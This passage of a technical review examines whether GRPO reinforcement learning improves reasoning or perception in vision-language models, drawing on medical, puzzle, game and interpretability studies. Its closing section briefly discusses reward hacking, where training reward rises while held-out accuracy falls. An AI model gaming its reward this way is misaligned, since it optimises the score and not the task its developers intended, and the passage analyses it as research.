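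One published response suggests why the steps add so little. Shown an abdominal CT scan, the model wrote that the abnormality was "not immediately clear", mentioned a dense mass, and correctly chose urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract). Two of the other three options, pneumonia and sinusitis, affect the lungs and sinuses, so recognising the abdomen was enough to rule them out. The written reasoning added nothing further. The researchers also suggest that a model without examples of medical reasoning falls back on general habits and describes scans wrongly.

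Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, changed only the prompt. They gave seven existing models five sets of medical questions with two prompts, one asking for a word or phrase and the other for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Reasoning step by step lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 points, for Grok-4-fast, and 14.3 points, for Hulu-Med, a medical model. But the step-by-step prompt helped Qwen3-VL on general benchmarks.

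They blame perception: if a model describes a scan wrongly at the start, every later step builds on the mistake. To test this, they gave four models the coordinates of the relevant region in each SLAKE image, a description of the image by an expert-level model, or both:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with both aids | Step by step, with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
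| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

The aids helped step-by-step answers more than direct ones, as the explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning regained its advantage in three models, but its lead there is at most 0.2 points, so at best reasoning stopped hurting performance. The descriptions may also have stated some of the answers, leaving the models only to copy them. Hulu-Med's loss may come partly from a prompt that requires a format unlike the short answers the model handles well.

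Wu and colleagues don't say which of the seven models were trained with reinforcement learning. Alibaba describes a reinforcement learning stage for the Qwen3-VL family, using SAPO, but Google, OpenAI and xAI don't publish full training details for the three closed models. Wu and colleagues didn't test any of the seven both before and after GRPO, so their results can't show that GRPO caused the losses.

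Blurring or removing the images hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones. That seems to conflict with visual forgetting, which would make a reasoning model less dependent on the image. Both can be true if the model relies on the image mainly to write its initial description, and then relies on that description. A blurred scan would then cause errors throughout the reasoning, and even with a clear scan, the model would be unlikely to recover from a wrong first sentence.

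## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and image types

If GRPO teaches a model to reason, the model should improve on questions unlike those in its training data. Many shortcuts work on only one dataset, so an out-of-distribution test can expose them. But test material can differ from the training data in several ways, and most of these differences don't require the model to reason in steps.

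### Four ways for a test to be new

Suppose a model has been trained to answer whether the stomach is distended in CT scans. Testing it on CT scans from another hospital keeps the task the same but would show whether it relies on some quirk of the original scanner. Asking the same question about ultrasound images changes the imaging type, so the model has to recognise a stomach that looks quite different. Asking which organ a CT scan shows changes the question type. Each test may require only a single act of recognition, so a good score is weak evidence of multi-step reasoning.

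A test can also require more steps than the training problems did. For example, researchers could train a model on geometry problems that take two steps of inference and test it on problems that take eight, with diagrams that are no harder to read. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve about 90% of the two-step problems and 66% of the eight-step ones. A model that had only memorised common two-step problems would do little better than guessing on the eight-step ones.

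Only this kind of test gives direct evidence about multi-step reasoning, and researchers rarely run it on VLMs. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran one on strings and logic circuits, without images. Ye and colleagues came closer to such a test for VLMs by training on plots of 8 or 12 points and testing on plots of 20. Finding the lowest of 20 points takes more comparisons, but the question still has the same two parts.

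Tasks and image types count as new if they were absent from the reinforcement learning. But the base model learned from web pages and public datasets, which may include the test images or even their answers. Training on MRI scans could then raise the score on X-rays by sharpening the model's use of what it had already learned about X-rays, which would be useful but would not show that it had learned to reason.

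### From MRI to CT and X-ray

The early medical results, from 2025, look like strong evidence of transfer. Besides MedVLM-R1, their GRPO model, Pan and colleagues trained a copy of the same base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the same 600 MRI questions with SFT on the correct answers. They then tested both models on 300 questions for each of three imaging types:

| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
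| Random guessing | 25.00% | 30.25% | 26.00% |
| Untrained | 61.67% | 50.67% | 53.00% |
| SFT | 94.00% | 54.33% | 34.00% |
| GRPO | 95.33% | 70.33% | 69.00% |

GRPO and SFT did about equally well on MRI. On X-rays, GRPO raised accuracy by 16 points, while SFT lowered it by 19. That difference amounts to 105 of 300 questions, far too many to be chance. GRPO gained about 34 points on MRI and an average of 18 on the other two image types, so roughly half of the gain carried over.

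However, only the imaging type was new. The training and test questions came from the same collection of medical benchmarks, and the published examples mostly test recognition. One asks whether a chest X-ray shows lungs, a bladder, a brain or a heart. In another, about a spinal MRI, the model ruled out stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because they affect other organs, a method that works equally well on a CT scan. It then picked one of the two remaining options without giving a reason.

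The model did much worse on open-ended questions and failed on pathology and OCT images. Pan and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen too few such images before. If they are right, GRPO helps only where the base model already has relevant knowledge. But *Med-R1* reports a conflicting result with the same base model. After GRPO training on MRI questions alone, accuracy rose from 35.14% to 75.59% on OCT images and from 36.85% to 66.31% on microscope images. Its MRI training set had about 25,500 questions, roughly 40 times as many as Pan and colleagues used, and they came from the same benchmark as the test questions.

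### Eight imaging types and five question types

*Med-R1* used 80% of the questions about each imaging type in that benchmark, OmniMedVQA, for training and the rest for testing. Averaged over all 64 combinations of training type and test type, accuracy rose from 38.11% to 69.91% with GRPO, but only to 54.07% with SFT. The GRPO average is also higher than the 68.05% of Qwen2-VL-72B, which has 36 times as many parameters.

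However, eight of the 64 combinations test a model on the imaging type it trained on, where accuracy averages 96.7%. The other 56 test a model on unseen imaging types, where accuracy averages 66.1%. This is slightly below the larger model but still a gain of 28 points. Models trained to answer without written reasoning average 68.8% on the same 56 combinations, so the gains that carry over don't depend on written reasoning.

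The researchers also trained one model on each of five question types:

| Question type | Untrained model | Models trained on another type | Model trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the imaging type | 59.90% | 97.3–98.6% | 99.46% |
| Identifying anatomy | 30.70% | 52.3–56.6% | 96.06% |
| Diagnosing disease | 36.53% | 55.4–59.9% | 98.25% |
| Grading lesions | 43.58% | 55.5–73.9% | 86.24% |
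| Other attributes | 42.19% | 70.9–84.1% | 96.59% |

Training a model to name the imaging type raised its accuracy at diagnosis from 36.53% to 55.43%, and training on anatomy raised it only slightly more, to 59.07%. Learning to tell a CT scan from an MRI scan can hardly teach a model to recognise diseases, so the models probably learned something more general from both kinds of training, such as choosing one of the listed options in the required form.

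Results from a newer base model also support this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 54.24% across the eight imaging types and reached 72.57% after GRPO without written reasoning. The older 2B model started 16 points lower and reached almost the same accuracy. Much of its larger gain may therefore have come from basics that the newer model had already learned. But the answer format can't easily explain GRPO's lead over SFT, because SFT teaches the format too.

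Transfer between imaging types was weaker in other experiments. When Jeddi and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one kind of MedMNIST image, its accuracy on other kinds hardly changed.

*OpenMedReason* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared released medical VLMs on a wider range of tasks. It didn't include MedVLM-R1 or Med-R1, but it included a 7B MedVLThinker model, also trained with GRPO in 2025. That model averaged 53.64% on seven sets of medical questions, compared with 49.71% for its base model. Almost half of the gain came from one set, SLAKE. On seven image-classification tasks, covering images such as skin lesions, brain MRI and mammograms, the trained model averaged 42.18%, slightly below the base model's 43.12%.

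### Imitating reasoning or learning from rewards

Pan and colleagues compared GRPO against SFT on answers alone. SFT on written reasoning is a stronger baseline, and two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about it.

In *SFT or RL?* (April 2025), Chen, Tu and colleagues argued that SFT teaches "pseudo reasoning", in which a model copies an expert's hesitations and self-corrections without the ability behind them. To make their training data, VLAA-Thinking, they had GPT-4o describe each image and DeepSeek-R1, which can't see images, write the reasoning from the description. Another model then removed mentions of the description, and a final check kept only the examples with correct answers.

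SFT on this data lowered scores sharply. Across six visual math and logic benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8% before training, 21.6% after SFT on 25,000 examples, and 12.7% after SFT on 126,000. With GRPO alone, it averaged 35.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B also did worse when SFT came before GRPO, averaging 19.8% compared with 32.5% after GRPO alone.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning develops through reinforcement learning and not through SFT. Their scores show that this particular SFT did harm, but not that the reasoning learned through GRPO is any more genuine. DeepSeek-R1 could use only the visual details in the description, so its reasoning was a poor example of how to read an image. For the set of 25,000, the researchers also chose the examples that were least predictable to two Qwen models. This was meant to select hard examples, but it also favours text unlike what those models would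 write.

In December, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison with reasoning written by Qwen2.5-VL models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They kept only solutions that ended in the right answer, and drew the SFT and GRPO questions from the same source. These are the averages on four visual mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
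|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models and did slightly worse on the strongest. SFT with 2,000 examples was about as accurate as GRPO with 20,000. With more than 10,000 examples, SFT levelled off or got slightly worse, while GRPO kept improving. Yu and colleagues attribute SFT's lead on weaker models to the training signal, because many of a weak model's GRPO groups contain no right answer, while SFT provides a worked solution every time.

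Part of SFT's advantage may come from the teacher, however, as it did for the distilled models that Yue and colleagues tested. SFT uses solutions written by the 32B model, which can contain steps that a smaller model would rarely find, while GRPO only checks the small model's own answers.

Neither SFT nor GRPO had a clear advantage when Yu and colleagues tested these mathematics-trained models on five general visual benchmarks that require little reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 69.3% to 67.4% with SFT and to 67.1% with GRPO. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 0.8 to 2 points with either method. On text-only tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better after SFT than after GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO matched or beat SFT alone.

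The source of the reasoning probably explains why the two studies disagree. When Yu and colleagues replaced the Qwen-written reasoning with reasoning from other sources, SFT caused larger losses on general visual benchmarks. Imitating text close to its own style seems to disturb a model less. Qwen2-VL-7B is a striking case, because doing SFT before GRPO cost it almost 13 points in the April study and gained it 4.5 in December. (The studies used different benchmarks and some different settings, so the sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable.)

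GRPO can also overfit its training questions. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 or 10,000 problems, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems from benchmarks such as We-Math peaked and then declined. Doing SFT first reduced this overfitting. So it would be wrong to equate SFT with memorisation and reinforcement learning with generalisation.

### Visual skills that are hard to put into words

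*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles based on textbooks and tests for children under 12. The tasks include finding the shape that differs from the rest, counting the blocks in a stack, and following a line across several others to see where it leads. In January 2026, adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model tested, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with GRPO on 1,400 puzzles made in the same way:

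| Category | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Visual tracking | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Spatial perception | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Pattern recognition | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| All puzzles | 13.1% | 17.9% |

The overall gain of 4.8 points is about 19 puzzles. Visual tracking, which includes following lines and solving mazes, was the only category that didn't improve. Its accuracy fell, but the percentages fit a set of 83 tracking puzzles, so the drop is one puzzle and isn't evidence that GRPO made tracking worse. Within the category, accuracy fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines and from 20.0% to 15.0% on mazes, but rose from 5.6% to 13.9% on metro maps.

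Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO helps mainly by encouraging longer, more structured written reasoning, and that this helps little when the visual information is hard to describe. A model can write that a pattern turns by 90 degrees at each step and work out what comes next. But to follow a curve through a tangle, it needs the curve's exact position at every crossing, which is hard to put into words. In one example, Gemini described each line's route in words but switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

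A lack of training signal might also explain part of the result. On one type of line puzzle, the model scored zero both before and after GRPO, and it may never have solved a similar one during training. This explanation is less convincing for mazes, where the model started at 20% and still didn't improve.

The test puzzles were new images of the same kinds of task used in training. They were also harder, since the untrained model solved only 13.1% of them, compared with 34.2% of the training puzzles. The gains show some transfer to harder puzzles of the same kinds, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could solve new kinds of puzzle or combine more steps.

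### How much of a medical gain comes from GRPO

In medicine, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues provide a rare measurement of what GRPO adds after extensive SFT. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 446,000 medical questions with written reasoning. For about 193,000 of them, AI models had written the reasoning from the captions and text of biomedical articles, and a further check removed claims that the source didn't support. They then applied GRPO to 5,120 other questions:

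| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 49.6% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| SLAKE | 62.26% | 80.52% | 85.10% |
| MedXpertQA | 22.62% | 26.16% | 24.95% |
| JAMA clinical cases | 35.34% | 38.42% | 39.97% |

SFT accounts for 9.2 points of the average gain and GRPO for 1.3. (The first row is recalculated from the individual scores, because the published average for the untrained model doesn't match them.)

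MedXpertQA and the JAMA cases are the two out-of-distribution tests. Of the seven tests, they also come closest to measuring multi-step reasoning, since many of their questions require combining image findings with medical knowledge and a patient's history. Their average score rose by 3.3 points with SFT and by 0.2 with GRPO. GRPO raised the score on one test and lowered it on the other.

SFT used 87 times as many questions as GRPO, and no model was trained with GRPO alone. These figures therefore measure what each stage contributed to this recipe, not what either method could achieve with equal data. The final model also improved from 43.12% to 65.07% on the seven image-classification tasks, but the SFT data included examples from all seven datasets, so that gain isn't evidence of transfer to new tasks.

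Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also built a held-out test of 1,500 questions that scores the written reasoning as well as the answer. For each question, GPT-5-mini turned a reference explanation into a checklist of visual observations (perception), general medical facts (knowledge) and inferences about the case (rationale). The checklist for one question about a fractured pelvis includes whether the response mentions bone fragments on the left, describes what a normal pelvis looks like and links the fragments to an abnormal finding.

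The score for each part is the share of checklist items that a response covers, multiplied by the share of covered items it gets right. From the untrained model to the final one, perception rose from 34.3 to 65.2, knowledge from 34.5 to 85.0, and rationale from 43.5 to 83.1. Most of the improvement came from covering more items. For perception, coverage rose from 45.1% to 74.3%, while correctness rose from 76.0% to 87.8%.

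A model can raise its coverage by learning what the reference explanations usually include. GPT-5-mini helped write both the SFT examples and the reference explanations, and both go from visual evidence to clinical interpretation to answer. The final model covered more of the visual observations than GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, but a larger share of those two models' observations were correct, about 91% for each. So the higher scores probably reflect both better explanations and a closer match to the expected format.

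Baghbanzadeh and colleagues scored the reasoning of the untrained and final models, but not of the model after SFT but before GRPO. They did score the answers of all three models on this test. Accuracy rose from 47.11% to 77.39% with SFT, and then to 78.51% with GRPO. Since GRPO added only 1.1 points to accuracy, it would be hard to credit it with much of the improvement in reasoning.

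## What changes inside the network

A model that starts to solve the triangle problem may have got better at recognizing that the angle at A is 40°, at computing (180 − 40)/2, or at using the recognized angle in the calculation. To distinguish between these improvements in vision, reasoning and the link between them, researchers compare a model's internal workings before and after reinforcement learning, or alter part of the network and check how the answers change.

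The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). Each layer updates the vector of every token, partly through attention to earlier tokens.

### Three abilities behind one score

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took models apart and reassembled them, a method they call "Frankenstein-style". They studied OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual, three families of Qwen-based VLMs whose developers had released one version after SFT and another after GRPO.

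They measured three abilities, each as a share of test questions:

- **Vision:** the model answers a general question correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one.
- **Vision-to-reasoning alignment:** the model solves a visual mathematics problem with the image, and also with a black image plus a text description of the original.
- **Text reasoning:** the model solves a mathematics problem that has no image.

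| Family | Vision, SFT → RL | Alignment, SFT → RL | Text reasoning, SFT → RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage of training. After reinforcement learning, however, vision scores fell in two of the three model families, and only alignment scores improved in all three. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per test, so a three-point gain may mean only three more correct answers.

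The alignment measure also depends partly on text reasoning. A model that gets better at solving problems from text will solve more of the described problems, so its alignment score can rise even if its use of images hasn't changed. The vision measure is flawed because a lucky guess with the black image counts against the model.

### Which layers see and which reason

To find where the model uses visual information, Li and colleagues prepared pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the word shown or the number of objects. They ran the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one image and, at a chosen layer, replaced its image tokens with those from the other. If the answer changes, the layers from that point on must still be using the image tokens. If it stays the same, the model had probably already moved the information it needed into the text tokens.

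Recognising an object depended mostly on the first third of the layers. Reading words, locating objects and counting them depended on the first two-thirds. To test reasoning, the researchers made the model skip one layer at a time while it solved text-only mathematics problems. Errors rose most when it skipped layers in the last third.

The boundaries between the thirds of the network are chosen for convenience, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Skipping a late layer can also cause errors unrelated to reasoning, because the last layers prepare the choice of the next word.

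They then compared the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both SFT and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. To study the shape of the changes, they split each layer's change $\Delta W$ into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each part has a simple effect: when a layer's input points in the direction $v_i$, the part adds something in the direction $u_i$ to the output, with a strength of $\sigma_i$. In the middle and late layers, the strengths fell off faster for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so a few directions accounted for more of the change. (The published formula subtracts the base model's weights in both cases. If Li and colleagues applied it literally, the figures for reinforcement learning also include the changes from SFT.)

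When a weight change is concentrated, its one strong part could amplify a connection that the base model already used, which would be sharpening. But it could equally connect two skills that the base model rarely used together, such as reading an angle and subtracting it from 180. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that GRPO can produce new combinations of this kind in text. We can't tell the two cases apart from the size and shape of a weight change.

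### Transplanting and freezing layers

Li and colleagues next copied thirds of the reinforcement-learned model into the SFT model, without further training. This tests transferability: if the SFT model improves, the copied layers contain something useful that works without the rest of the trained network. The table shows the change from the SFT model in alignment, followed by the change in text reasoning:

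| Layers copied from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2, −5 | +10, +19 | 0, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +2 | +6, −4 | +4, +5 |
| Late | +3, −5 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Early and middle | +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Middle and late | +4, +3 | +5, +1 | +3, +4 |
| Early and late | 0, −5 | +11, +12 | −5, +7 |
| All (the RL model itself) | +6, 0 | +8, +2 | +3, +7 |

Copying the middle and late layers was the only transplant that improved both alignment and text reasoning in every model family, and Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes are in those layers. But copying the early and middle layers did about as well on average, with a slightly larger gain in alignment and a slightly smaller one in text reasoning. The evidence is stronger for the middle layers, since every transplant that included them improved alignment.

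The largest gain in the table came from replacing only the early layers of the MMR1 SFT model with those of the reinforcement-learned model, which raised its text reasoning score from 60 to 79. This gain is also the hardest to explain. The early layers can't simply have carried over an ability from the donor model, which scored only 62 itself. The transplant may have disturbed the SFT model in a way that happened to help, for example by changing the length or format of its answers.

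Freezing tests necessity. The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner while preventing one third of the layers from changing. If a gain disappears, it needed changes in those layers. If it survives, training can achieve it by changing other layers, even if the frozen ones matter in an ordinary run. The last column averages MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse:

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Text reasoning | Benchmark average |
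|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0% |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3% |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6% |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6% |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2% |

With the late layers frozen, text reasoning still rose from 26 to 34, as in the unfrozen run, and alignment kept six points of its eight-point gain. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvement. Freezing the middle layers gave the highest text reasoning score of all, but it also caused the clearest loss, with vision falling to 25.

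The unfrozen run ended slightly below the SFT model on average across the three benchmarks, so there was no average gain for freezing to eliminate. The unfrozen run's MathVision score fell from 18.4% to 14.1%. The runs used very small batches, with four responses per question and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The SFT model scored 26 for text reasoning in this experiment but 78 in the transplant experiment. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, but cut-off responses are one possible cause.

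Together, the two experiments are moderate evidence that reinforcement learning makes useful changes in the middle layers. They don't show that improved reasoning requires changes in any particular third of the network.

### Winning games and reading the screen

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four game environments. In FrozenLake, the model has to cross a grid without falling into holes. In EzPoints, it has to add or multiply two cards to make 12. In Sokoban, it has to push boxes onto targets, and in Navigation, it has to find an object in simulated rooms. The rewards came mainly from completing the task.

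Success rose from 1.56% to 81.25% in EzPoints, from 15.62% to 78.13% in FrozenLake and from 13.47% to 80.35% in Sokoban. To test whether the model's perception had also improved, the researchers gave it simple tasks on still images from each environment, which were to count holes or boxes, read the number on a circled card, or identify the object straight ahead. Accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points, while SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment brought no improvement.

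Better vision can explain only a small part of the success in EzPoints. Before training, the model could already read 82.22% of the circled cards, even though the researchers had blurred the images, yet it won fewer than 2% of games. It probably had more to learn about the procedure than about reading cards. The procedure requires choosing exactly one card or operator per turn and ending with an equals sign.

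Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to answer the same questions from the model's internal vectors at 11 points during training. The probes on the vision encoder's output hardly improved. In FrozenLake, their accuracy stayed between 65.56% and 68.89%, while the accuracy of probes on layer 17 of the language model rose from 80.56% to a peak of 93.33%. In Sokoban, the encoder probes stayed between 20.71% and 23.57%, and the layer 17 probes rose from 47.86% to 63.57%. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B in FrozenLake showed the same pattern.

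The flat encoder probe scores are the evidence for "not how to perceive" in the paper's title, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The language model gets information about the image only through the encoder, so the information that let the layer 17 probes count boxes with 47.86% accuracy before training must have been in the encoder's output. Probes on that output reached only about 22%. If they missed that much information, they could also have missed improvements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a flat probe score doesn't rule out changes in the encoder.

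The probes show that the untrained model failed to use information it had. It counted the holes in FrozenLake correctly only 28.89% of the time, although a probe on its language layers did so 80.56% of the time. Jeddi and colleagues found a similar gap using linear probes of medical vision encoders.

In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or SFT, then detached the encoders and tested them on standard vision tasks. The GRPO encoder did better than the SFT encoder, scoring 53.94% against 52.01% at classifying ImageNet photographs and 35.54% against 33.71% at labelling regions of an image. But the comparison has no score for the encoder before this training, so GRPO may have improved it, or SFT may have damaged it while GRPO left it mostly unchanged. The second possibility would fit the flat probe results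 in the game experiments.

### What attention to the image can prove

The first half of the title, "where to attend", rests on a measure called relative attention per token. It divides the average attention that image tokens receive by the average for all tokens, so a value of 1 means an image token gets as much attention as the average token. During training, the value for image tokens rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578, while that for text tokens fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600. These figures imply that image tokens made up about 72% of the input and that their total share of attention rose from roughly 24.5% to 25.8%.

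To test whether such a small shift could matter, Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the image in the untrained model. They added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the second half of the layers, which multiplies each token's weight by the same factor before the weights are rescaled to add up to one:

| Questions about | Untrained model | With added image attention |
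|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.89% | 33.89% |
| EzPoints | 82.22% | 83.33% |
| Sokoban | 25.00% | 27.86% |
| Navigation | 78.75% | 80.50% |

Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy in three environments and left it unchanged in the fourth. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that attention contributes to the gains. But judging by the percentages, the model answered just two more questions correctly in EzPoints and four more in Sokoban. The researchers also tested only questions about images, so the experiment doesn't show that extra attention helps a model win games.

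Zhang and colleagues found a small shift in attention from text towards the image as a whole. This does not show that reinforcement learning teaches a model *where* to look. The constant is the same for every image token, so it raises attention to a hole and to the empty ice beside it by the same factor. The measure of relative attention also combines all image tokens. Li and colleagues found a similar increase in attention to the image in the later layers of all three of their model families.

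*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attention before and after reinforcement learning in another kind of model, one that repeatedly revises its own images. The pattern of attention within the image hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.98 between the attention maps on ten recorded sequences. This suggests that training mainly changed what the model wrote. Overall attention to the image could still have risen slightly, because multiplying every value in a map by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

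Even a large shift in attention would not prove that the model used what the image shows. A layer computes the image's contribution to a new token as

$$h=\sum_j a_jv_j$$

where $a_j$ is the attention to image token $j$, and $v_j$ is the information the layer takes from that token. Attention to the angle mark at A does little good if $v_j$ doesn't represent 40°, or if later layers ignore it. The same caution applies to the attention curve behind "visual forgetting".

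*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found many cases in which VLMs attended to the right part of an image but still answered incorrectly. The study used images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. In several families of VLMs, the deeper layers attended much more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The models answered more accurately when the researchers used these attention patterns to highlight the relevant part of the image, so the patterns do contain useful information. But high attention to the stomach on a CT scan, for example, doesn't establish that the model detected whether the stomach was distended.

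### Whether perception or reasoning sets the limit

Another approach is to help a model with only one part of the task on questions it gets wrong. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for four VLMs, using 200 examples from each of 17 benchmarks.

A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6-Luna) helps with perception by describing the image without seeing the question, and the original model then tries again with that description. The stronger model helps with reasoning by answering from a description written by the original model. An error counts as recoverable through reasoning only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself.

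For example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find where two lines cross on an economic graph, and it read the value as 500. GPT-5.6-Luna's description placed both lines at 400, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly when given that description. The error therefore counts as one that better perception can fix.

If $F$ is the set of errors, $P$ the errors that better perception corrects and $R$ those that better reasoning corrects, the measures are

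$$\text{perceptual headroom}=\frac{|P|}{|F|},\qquad \text{reasoning headroom}=\frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

An error can belong to both sets or to neither. For Qwen3-VL-4B, perception led by 0.42 to 0.13 on PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, while reasoning led by 0.57 to 0.46 on MMMU. On MathVista, perception led for all four models, although researchers usually treat it as a reasoning benchmark. But the two kinds of help together corrected only about 18% to 26% of MathVista errors, so it would be wrong to call most failures there perceptual.

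The procedure also allows four attempts when testing perception but only two when testing reasoning. In the perception test, the original model answers using each stronger model's description, both with and without the image, and one success is enough. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions could therefore inflate perceptual headroom more than reasoning headroom.

Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought smaller relative gains on benchmarks with more room for improvement in perception, and larger ones where better reasoning could correct more of the recoverable errors. GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score on MathVision from 13.5% to 18.1% but lowered its score on PerceptionBench from 22.7% to 21.3%. The training set included math problems, so similarity between training and test questions could explain part of this pattern.

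A controlled experiment in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Two VLMs with about 2 billion parameters each transcribed a picture of a Sudoku or a graph before solving it. The researchers could then check the transcription separately and test reasoning by supplying a correct transcription. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception in all four combinations of model and task.

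They attribute this to the reward, which correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). A model that transcribes a Sudoku perfectly but makes one mistake in solving it gets no reward for the transcription. However, the comparison favours reasoning, because a misread digit often leaves a Sudoku with no solution. Reasoning counted as correct therefore usually started from a correct transcription, so its correlation with the reward partly reflects perception.

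To strengthen perception, Yang and colleagues propose GRAD, which adds a term for attention to GRPO. In each group of responses, it takes the one with the highest reward and records how that response distributed its attention over the image. Training then pulls the attention of the below-average responses towards this pattern:

$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{mean}_i\big(w_i\,D(p_i,p_{\text{best}})\big),\qquad w_i=\max(-\hat{A}_i,0)$$

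$L$ is a loss that training reduces, $p_i$ is the attention pattern of response $i$, and $D$ measures how far that pattern is from the best response's pattern. The mean covers only the below-average responses. With two right answers out of eight, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, so its weight is 0.58.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, average of seven benchmarks | 44.0 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
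| Qwen3-VL-4B, average of seven benchmarks | 54.6 | 57.0 | 59.5 |

Choosing a good target seems to matter. When the researchers picked the target response at random and no longer limited the comparison to image tokens, the 2B model's average fell to 45.5, below ordinary GRPO. But the best response in a group may be a lucky guess, and GRAD would then train the model to copy attention that had nothing to do with the answer.

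All these results come from one random seed. GRAD's lead over GRPO was about as large on MathVision (3.0 points at 2B and 3.4 at 4B) as on PerceptionBench (3.1 and 2.2), so the scores alone don't show that GRAD works by improving perception. Repeating the headroom test on the 4B model after training gives stronger evidence, because perceptual headroom fell on five of the seven benchmarks with GRAD and on two with GRPO.

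## What happens when the reward is changed

GRAD steers attention because rewarding only right answers does not directly control where the model looks. The same reasoning can be tested on shortcuts in general. If models bypass the image or the written steps because only the final answer earns reward, rewarding something else as well should make them do it less. Ye and colleagues changed the questions so that models had to use the image to earn the reward. The studies below keep ordinary questions and change what training favours.

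### A rising reward and falling accuracy

The reward curve can be misleading. Yu and colleagues saw accuracy on We-Math fall while the GRPO reward kept rising. Their reward gave a weight of 0.9 to a correct answer and 0.1 to the right format, so most of any large rise had to come from more correct answers on the training problems. They call such rewards deceptive and describe the result as reward hacking.

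Ordinary overfitting would explain the fall in We-Math accuracy equally well. The scoring rule rewarded right answers as intended, but the model may have learned habits that worked only on its training problems. Testing it on held-out problems from the same source would help show what it had learned. If accuracy kept rising on those problems while it fell on We-Math, the model would have learned something specific to the source. If accuracy fell on both, memorised answers would be the more likely cause.

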